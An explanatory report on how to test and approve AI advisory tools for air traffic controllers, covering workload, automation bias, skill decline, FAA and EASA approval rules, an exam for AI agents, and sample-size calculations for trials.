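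Battiste and colleagues did not measure rated workload, so their results can't show whether an early burden faded, but they do show that habits can still be changing after eight weeks. If the trial had ended at the midterm, the researchers would have concluded that early training made students prefer the tools.

Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* says that people often come to distrust automation as they use it more, and that trust keeps falling when the automation is right less than 70 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is close to the 65 percent at which Rein and colleagues estimated that automation starts to help, although the two figures measure different things. With a tool of that quality, workload ratings would probably improve over the months as controllers stopped reading the advice.

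### Does practice prevent over-reliance?

Controllers can get faster with practice without becoming more careful. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency (poor monitoring of automation) and automation bias. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

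Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Tactical controllers generally work under these conditions. When a pilot is calling, checking advice that is nearly always right is an obvious task to cut back on, and each check skipped without harm makes skipping the next one seem more reasonable.

Two of the explanations might apply to the same controller at different times. In the first month, judging time might fall from 15 seconds to eight because the controller has learned where to look. By the sixth month, it might have fallen to three because the controller has stopped checking the advice. The ratings would improve throughout, and a trial that tested responses to wrong advice only in the first month would not detect that the checking had stopped.

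In the experiment described in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), workload ratings did not predict how well people responded when automation failed. Participants managed simulated traffic with imperfect automation that detected and resolved conflicts, and they had to step in when it missed one. They regularly rated their workload, fatigue and trust. Among people with average or high trust, a rise in trust above their own usual level led to slower responses when the automation next failed.

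Trust ratings could therefore be useful in a long trial, especially if evaluators compare each controller's ratings with their earlier ones. Some trust in a good tool is justified, but rising trust is a concern when controllers also become worse at telling good advice from wrong advice.

### What starts the learning again

A software update can undo some of what controllers have learned. A retrained model may give different advice in a familiar situation even though the display looks the same. Controllers who knew when to doubt the old version may then misjudge which suggestions to doubt.

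In the worst case, each update would return workload to its initial level. For the better tool in the earlier example, updates every 10 shifts would then keep average workload at about 3.3 indefinitely, and updates would have to be at least 40 shifts apart for the tool to save any effort overall. Most updates should raise workload much less than that, but developers who update a tool every two weeks may be preventing controllers from getting used to it.

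A controller who has been ignoring the tool won't notice when an update improves it, and may need a demonstration before trying it again. If an update makes the tool worse, controllers who have stopped checking its advice won't notice.

Rare failures are hard to learn from because most controllers won't see one for a long time. Suppose a controller sees 120 advisories in a shift and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. The controller would see a dangerous one every 83 shifts on average, and would have an 85 percent chance of seeing none in the first 14 shifts. Most controllers would find that the tool seems to take no extra effort before they had seen it fail badly.

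A failure by the tool may also raise workload again. A controller who has just caught a dangerous suggestion will probably check later ones more carefully, which will take more time. This is a sensible reaction, so managers shouldn't treat the higher workload ratings as a fault in the controller or necessarily as a reason to withdraw the tool.

The more automation does, the more it helps when it works and the worse the problems when it fails, according to a general argument in slides from a talk published by NASA. The proposed remedy is to make the software transparent enough that people understand what it is doing and can take over. Explanations have drawbacks for controllers, as the simulator trials showed, but spending a few seconds reading them may be more useful during a failure than during routine traffic.

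If a tool fails in the middle of a busy hour, a controller who has been accepting its suggestions may not know the traffic well enough to return to manual work. This can happen on the first day of use. Controllers can also lose skill more slowly, over months in which they seldom have to find a conflict or work out a solution unaided.

de Rooij (2025), in a dissertation on controllers who work with more advanced automation, quotes a warning by Hancock that people whom a system rarely requires to respond will rarely respond when it does require them to. The warning is plausible, but the experiments described here lasted hours or days and tested the immediate problem. They can't show how fast a qualified controller's skills decline after a year with an AI adviser.

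An operator could fairly easily check whether controllers become slower to find conflicts without the tool. Before the tool is introduced, each controller would work a simulated hour without it, and evaluators would record how early the controller found each conflict. Repeating this every six months would reveal any decline and also give controllers practice. Evaluators could use the same visits to test how controllers respond to wrong advice from the tool, which would avoid the need for a separate test.

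Controllers may also need to relearn the tool after time away from it. Planners at Paris seem to have assumed this when they scheduled 4-Flight's return in January.

New staff go through the learning curve from the beginning, but they learn the job and the tool together, whereas qualified controllers have to fit the tool into an existing way of working. The results from the California students suggest that early exposure doesn't have to create lasting dependence, since both groups ended up using voice about equally. But voice was the faster method, which gave the students a reason to use it. Trainees could have less reason to move away from an AI adviser, because accepting a ready-made solution may be easier than working one out.

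Battiste and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vu and colleagues that compared teaching students manual methods first with teaching them manual methods and new tools together. Students who learned both together managed traffic more efficiently, and the difference appeared mainly among the weaker students. Because the experiment measured efficiency, it does not show which group would have coped better if the tools had failed.

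Trainees also have no earlier workload to compare with. A workload rating of 2.8 from someone who has always had the tool could mean that it saves effort, or that the trainee has never learned how much checking the job requires. Evaluators could compare these trainees with others who learned without the tool, but only while some control rooms still train people without it.

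## When has an AI assistant earned operational use?

An AI assistant is ready for operational use when its operator can show that controllers keep aircraft apart at least as well with it as without it, at a workload they can sustain. This must hold even when the advice is wrong or the tool has failed. American and European rules require some of this evidence but leave operators to decide how much extra workload is too much.

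### Approval in the United States

The FAA's process for new software includes two main steps. In the first, Safety Risk Management, analysts list what could go wrong with a change, judge how likely and how serious each hazard is, and plan how to reduce the risk. *Safety Risk Management* (2020), the FAA's guidance for new systems, covers peer review, which officials can approve the analysis, and how rigorously developers must build and check software. The second step, the In-Service Decision, allows operational use. According to the FAA's *Test and Evaluation Process Guidelines* (2020), the main purpose of testing is to inform this decision and related ones about readiness and deployment.

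The FAA (2016) divides that testing into three kinds. Developmental testing checks a system against its requirements, operational testing checks whether it meets the needs of the work, and site testing checks it in the facility that will use it. Site testing is especially important for an advisory tool because simulations can miss problems, as they did at Prestwick.

The FAA's *Acquisition Management Policy* (2016) also requires human factors engineering throughout a system's life, so that the system's requirements are "consistent with human capabilities and limitations". That is a good reason to measure workload, but that wording doesn't specify a measure or a limit. In Safety Risk Management, workload matters if the analysts treat overload as a hazard. The FAA appears to have no general pass mark for workload, so a tool could reach the In-Service Decision without anyone comparing its workload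 results with a limit.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) imposes further duties in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had to document these practices by April 3, 2026, more than five months before SMART's launch. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

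Of the seven duties, the impact assessment comes closest to a workload evaluation. It must compare the expected benefit with the existing process, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it. A named person then signs to accept the risk. But none of the duties covers controllers' workload or sets a pass mark, and the agency may support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". The FAA could therefore describe a lighter workload in words, without any ratings, and still meet this part of the memorandum.

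The duties may or may not apply to an advisory tool. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical functions of traffic control systems, and human oversight does not by itself exempt it. An agency can still determine in writing that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, for example because controllers weigh the advice against much other information. But if they accept nearly all of the advice without checking it, it is a principal basis for their decisions, regardless of the official procedures. The agency can learn whether they do so only by studying how they use the tool.

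Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. SMART's first weeks around Washington might have qualified, but use across all 22 en route centers is hard to call limited. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

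Representative Ocasio-Cortez and her colleagues asked the FAA in October whether SMART had an In-Service Decision and a signed safety document, whether the agency had skipped or shortened any review step to meet the launch date, and whether it had classified the tool as high-impact. The answers would show which of these safeguards the FAA applied before SMART affected real flights.

### Approval in Europe

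Under Regulation 2017/373, a European air traffic provider must assess the safety of a change before making it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how in *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017). The provider sets safety criteria, works out what the equipment, people and procedures must do to meet them, and documents the evidence in a safety case. It must also plan how to monitor whether the change still meets the criteria once in operation.

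The guidance lists "acceptable workload" as one example of what a safety requirement for people might specify. It gives no number and doesn't require every provider to measure workload. But a provider could require, for example, that a tool add no more than 0.3 points on the five-point ISA scale, and its safety case would then have to show that the tool met that limit. If a provider sets such a requirement, workload has a more definite role than it does under the American rules.

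Other parts of the guidance also suit AI tools well, although EASA wrote them for changes in general. The provider has to trace effects from one part of the system to the next until it finds no more, so an assessment of a tool for the tactical controller should also cover any extra telephone calls the planner gets. The evidence must come from known versions of the software, which makes it hard to justify retraining a model every two weeks based on last year's trial. EASA also warns that controllers who have practiced with a new tool may start to expect information in its format while they are still working with the old system.

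EASA is still preparing its AI-specific rules. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general standards for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The public could comment until March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but EASA had not published it by September. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 and the controller licensing rules among those the work will affect.

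Meanwhile, a provider introducing an AI adviser must follow the ordinary rules for changes. Air traffic equipment has a separate EU conformity process, and EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes updated guidance for it.

EASA's guidance on AI has developed faster than its rules. The guidance classifies AI tools by their relationship to the user. A tool that suggests a heading is Level 1, assistance, while one that acts under human oversight, as CODA would in its strongest mode, is closer to Level 2. In June, EASA (2026) issued a draft concept paper that extended the guidance to Level 3, where there may be no human present during the operation. These levels help a regulator decide what to examine, but they don't indicate the user's workload.

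EASA (2026) told an Asia-Pacific aviation conference in September that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also wants developers to provide more evidence the more people rely on the AI. A tool needs less evidence of its own reliability if controllers fully check every suggestion, but it also saves them less work. A developer who claims large savings because controllers no longer check should therefore provide much stronger evidence that the suggestions are right, and shouldn't cite controllers' checking as a reason to provide less.

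### An examination for AI controllers

Project BlueBird has built a test for AI agents that resembles a professional exam. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was adapted from the Basic course, a five-month program that all new trainee controllers at NATS take. Trainees control traffic in about 30 practice exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exams on exercises they have never seen. BlueBird recreated both sets in its own simulator. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but they can't see the exam exercises.

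In the exam, an instructor watches three half-hour runs and grades each competency on a four-step scale, from "Not Achieved" to "Fully Achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency, but no set number of marks guarantees one. A candidate may fail for a repeated flaw in technique but is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error.

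The grades rely on human judgment but don't seem arbitrary. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, and they graded agents about as consistently as trainees.

BlueBird tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, and neither has passed. Hawk follows rules that developers drew up from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon generates and adjusts possible paths to find efficient ones that meet its safety requirements. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

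| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assessors' comments on both agents report no loss of separation, but the course also requires controllers to give clearances that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds slowly or no further instruction follows. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk had not ensured this, plus one unsafe clearance. A trial that counted only losses of separation would have missed these failures.

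Passing the exam would show that an agent was competent at the core of a trainee's task, but not that its advice helps a colleague. In the exam, the agent sends its clearances straight to the simulated aircraft, and nobody has to read or agree with them. The real course also grades communication and human factors, the competencies most relevant to working with someone else, but BlueBird has left these out for now.

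Suppose an agent spots a conflict eight minutes ahead and finds a safe turn. In the exam, it issues the turn itself and earns a good mark. As an adviser, it displays the turn while the tactical controller is reading a clearance to another aircraft. The controller already has a different plan for the conflict, spends 15 seconds comparing the two, and keeps the original, so the agent's correct advice has only added work.

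Falcon may be less useful to controllers than its exam results suggest. It met the agreed exit conditions well, but its solutions looked less like the techniques that controllers learn, so a controller might need longer to check them. Conversely, an agent that is not safe enough to run a sector might still be good at reminding a planner which flights need a call to the next sector. The exam would be a good first test for a tool that suggests complete solutions to conflicts, but it would cover many skills that a simple reminder tool doesn't need.

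Veyrié and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the design of CODA. They argue that evaluators can't judge teamwork from task performance alone and should also measure workload, situation awareness, and how well people and software communicate and divide the work.

BlueBird already has most of what it needs for such a trial. Its simulator, described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), lets qualified controllers and AI agents act in the same simulation, and the controllers can question the agent, intervene and replay the traffic. Researchers could test the advice as well as the agent by having controllers work similar exercises with and without an agent's suggestions.

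### A test in three stages

None of the approval rules described here sets out a complete test of whether advice helps. The staged test below draws on the European safety case, the second launch at Prestwick and the measures from the simulator trials. The limits it sets are proposals that no regulator has adopted. The test is for tools that advise a tactical controller, but the same checks apply to the planner if the tool changes the planner's work. For a traffic manager's tool, evaluators should instead measure how long the manager takes to judge each recommendation and track what happens in the affected sectors.

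The table shows what a tool must achieve to move past each of the first two stages and to stay in use in the third. "Baseline" means the same controllers' results in similar traffic without the tool.

| Measure | Shadow mode and simulator | Limited live use | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload | No more than 0.3 ISA points above baseline | Same limit | Same limit at each facility |
| Peak workload | No more ratings of 5 or missed prompts than at baseline | No overload, with little help from spare staff | No more overload than before, even in the busiest season |
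| Situation awareness | Controllers answer questions about the traffic as well as at baseline | Ratings at baseline, and no later discovery of conflicts | Simulator checks every six months match the baseline |
| Wrong advice | Controllers reject dangerous suggestions about as reliably as they find conflicts unaided | No dangerous suggestion reaches an aircraft | Same result as in the first stage, checked every six months and after major updates |
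| Tool failure | Controllers finish a busy run safely after a sudden shutdown | Planned shutdowns in light traffic cause no problems | Staff can handle the permitted traffic without the tool |

Peak workload needs its own limit. Controllers answer 30 ISA prompts in an hour, or one every two minutes. If a tool raises four of the ratings from 3 to 5 and doesn't change the rest, the average rises by only 0.27 points. The tool would pass the first row of the table even though the controller was falling behind for about eight minutes.

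The limit for wrong advice is the hardest to set. Wrong advice made people less accurate in Strickland and colleagues' experiment, so a rule that wrong advice must never lower accuracy might exclude almost every tool. It makes more sense to set a strict limit on dangerous suggestions and weigh merely inefficient ones against the tool's benefits.

In shadow mode, a spare tactical controller and planner use the tool beside the team working the sector. This shows whether the advice suits real traffic and how long people take to judge it. The workload comparison and the tests of wrong advice and sudden shutdowns belong in a simulator, where the aircraft respond to the controllers being tested.

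The operator should hold the tool at this stage if the average is too uncertain to judge, if peaks or situation awareness are slightly worse, or if ratings are still improving with practice. Testing more controllers or running more sessions could resolve the uncertainty. The operator should send the tool back to its developers if practiced controllers clearly exceed the workload limit or report overload that they don't have without it. Missed conflicts, accepted dangerous advice or an unsafe return to manual work are also reasons to send it back, if they occur more often than chance or the baseline would explain. Withdrawing the tool at this point disrupts little because no control room depends on it.

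During **limited live use**, controllers use the tool in a few sectors in quieter hours, and another team stands ready to take over without it, as the paper-strip team did at Prestwick. Managers raise traffic in steps. They should hold it steady if average workload exceeds the limit, if anyone reports overload, or if situation awareness falls while workload stays the same. They should also hold it steady if controllers are slow to return to manual work after a planned shutdown of the tool.

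Managers should withdraw the tool at once if a dangerous suggestion reaches an aircraft, if controllers lose track of the traffic, or if they can't work safely after a shutdown. They should also withdraw it if controllers are still overloaded, or their average workload is still clearly too high, after practice and adjustments. The tool can return when engineers have fixed the cause and the simulator tests confirm the fix.

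Spare staff protect the traffic but can distort the workload measurements. A colleague who answers the telephone makes the tool look easier to use than it is. The last few weeks before the tool advances should therefore run with normal staffing at the desk, and the spare team should step in only if needed.

To widen use of the tool, the operator adds facilities one at a time, ideally in random order, so that those still waiting provide a comparison. It should stop adding them if workload, situation awareness or the handling of wrong advice is worse at a new facility than at earlier ones. If the problem lasts after controllers have had time to learn, or if they can no longer handle a failure safely, that facility should stop using the tool. A dangerous software fault is a reason to withdraw the tool everywhere.

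### How many controllers?

A finding of "no significant change" in workload, such as the one from CODA's final simulation with four controllers, does not show that workload stayed the same. To approve a tool, evaluators need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than the acceptable limit.

Each controller works similar traffic with and without the tool, and the evaluator takes the difference between the two average ratings. The number of controllers needed is about

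controllers = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation of the differences / limit)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of approving a tool that truly adds the full 0.3 points, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80 percent chance that a tool that adds nothing will pass. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the test needs (2.487 × 0.6 / 0.3)² = 24.7, or about 25 controllers. A correction for small samples adds one or two.

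The number changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Tool's true effect | Standard deviation | Limit | Controllers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 0.1 points | 0.6 | 0.3 | 14 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Adds 0.1 points | 0.6 | 0.3 | 56 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.15 | 99 |

With 25 controllers, the tool passes only if the trial's average increase is below about 0.09 points, because chance could have hidden some of the true increase. An average above about 0.51 would show that the tool exceeds the limit. Between those values, the fair decision is to delay the tool and collect more data. With four controllers, the same formula could only rule out an increase of about 0.75 points, which is far too large to be reassuring.

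The limit of 0.3 is also a choice. It equates to controllers pressing one button higher at three of every ten prompts. An operator whose sectors already run close to overload should choose a smaller limit, even though that requires a larger trial. The operator needs to set the limit before seeing the results.

A sample of 25 is also sized only for measuring average workload. Overload is rarer, so the trial may include too little of it to compare peaks well. If each of the 25 controllers faces four dangerous suggestions and together they accept ten, the estimated acceptance rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be about 5 to 17 percent. The uncertainty is even larger than that range suggests, because one careless controller could account for four of the ten.

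### How many uses without harm?

A clean record is weak evidence when it is short. If a tool has had no harmful event in a given number of uses, the highest rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of uses

Even if none of SMART's first 180 reroutes caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3/180, or about 1.7 percent. For a conflict adviser that gives 24 suggestions an hour, that rate would mean a harmful event about every two and a half hours. The actual rate is probably far lower, but 180 uses are too few to confirm that.

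An operator needs about 30,000 uses without harm to rule out a harm rate above one in 10,000. Twenty-five controllers who each see 120 suggestions in a shift would reach that number in ten shifts. SMART averaged 3.6 reroutes a day before it went nationwide, and at that pace reaching 30,000 would take nearly 23 years.

Even 30,000 uses may be weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the uses are independent and typical of later work. Ten calm shifts in April provide little evidence of how the tool will perform during thunderstorms in July, and a major software update can make the earlier record partly irrelevant.

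Evaluators can learn faster from near misses than from accidents. EASA's guidance on Regulation 2017/373 advises providers to focus on precursor events and signs of future safety performance, partly because precursors are more common than accidents. For an AI adviser, evaluators could count dangerous suggestions that controllers caught, conflicts that the tool missed, and times when a controller noticed an aircraft late. If controllers catch nine out of ten dangerous suggestions, counting all of them gives ten times as many cases as counting only the ones that got through.

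### The cost of waiting

This testing takes time, and the present system carries risks too. A tool that saved controllers effort would help most where staff are short, although the October letter treats the shortage of controllers as a reason for caution. Veyrié and colleagues describe rising traffic and limited staffing as pressures toward more automation, and EASA points out that some AI applications reduce existing risks. M-25-21 requires agencies to consider the effects of both using and not using AI.

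Testing a tool before using it can be worthwhile if the facility will use it for long enough. As a rough example, suppose a tool has a 90 percent chance of saving a facility 100 hours of effort a month and a 10 percent chance of adding 300. A facility that starts now and never finds out which kind of tool it has saves an average of 60 hours a month. A facility that tests for six months and then uses the tool only if it works saves nothing during the test and an average of 90 hours a month afterward. Testing first saves more in total after 18 months, including the test.

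The example favors testing by assuming that nobody would notice a bad tool in use. People would notice some failures quickly, but if managers cut traffic during the launch and nobody collected ratings beforehand, an increase in effort could easily go undetected. The example also counts only effort and leaves out collisions, which hours saved later can't make up for.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest for advice about conflicts, which reaches tactical controllers when they are busiest and can do harm within minutes. It is weaker for a tool that gathers data for traffic managers, who usually have time to check it. Bailey reports that EASA's first proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which fits this distinction.

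Operators can also shorten the wait by collecting baseline ratings while developers are still building the tool, and by running shadow mode alongside the simulator trials. Limited live use already brings some of the benefit. Operators should avoid dismissing staff or removing the old equipment before the tool has passed, because doing so makes the tool very hard to withdraw.

### Where the saved effort goes

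If a tool reduces controllers' workload, managers can keep the workload lower, send more traffic through the sector or employ fewer people. The last two options offset the reduction and change the conditions under which the tool passed its test.

In the time budget used earlier, a tactical controller spends 60 seconds on each aircraft and can handle 42 an hour, which takes 42 minutes. If a tool cut this to 54 seconds per aircraft, including the time spent judging its advice, the same 42 aircraft would take just under 38 minutes. Managers could then raise the limit to 46 aircraft, which would bring the controller's work back up to more than 41 minutes.

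| Aircraft per hour | Minutes of work with the tool | Minutes of work if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| 44 | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| 46 | 41.4 | 46.0 |

The right-hand column is the main reason to test again. If the tool fails at 42 aircraft, the controller is back to a normal full hour, but at 46 the controller is four minutes over the limit. The 18 minutes in reserve might absorb that, but the controller also has to rebuild a picture of the traffic that the tool was helping to manage. A traffic manager can reduce the flow after a failure, though aircraft already on their way will keep arriving for a while.

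The table's figures for the higher traffic levels are probably optimistic. If aircraft are spread over the same routes, the number of pairs that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft. Going from 42 to 46 aircraft increases traffic by about 10 percent but possible conflicts by about 20 percent. A conflict adviser would give more suggestions per aircraft, often close together, and the average of 54 seconds would no longer hold.

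Staff cuts have the same effect. If a tool saves each of ten controllers a tenth of their work, it saves one full job in total. A manager who removes that job leaves nine people working as hard as before, and if the tool fails, each has 11 percent more to do than in the original team of ten. These figures understate the effect of removing the planner, because the tactical controller also loses a second person who might notice a mistake. This is a realistic concern because the conflict probe URET made single-person staffing more common.

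The approval rules give regulators grounds to insist on a new assessment. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications, including significant changes to the context or scope of the AI's use. A higher traffic limit could well qualify. In Europe, staff are part of the system that a provider must assess, and EASA's guidance applies the same safety assessment whether or not the reason for a change is commercial. A provider that cuts a planner's position to save money should therefore have to show that the remaining controller can still cope.

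Before managers raise the limit from 42 to 46 aircraft an hour, controllers should handle 46 in the simulator, where the tool gives some dangerous advice and shuts down during the busiest ten minutes. If they pass, the operator can raise live traffic in steps while spare staff stand by. If they pass everything except the shutdown, the limit should stay at 42, even if they are comfortable while the tool is working.
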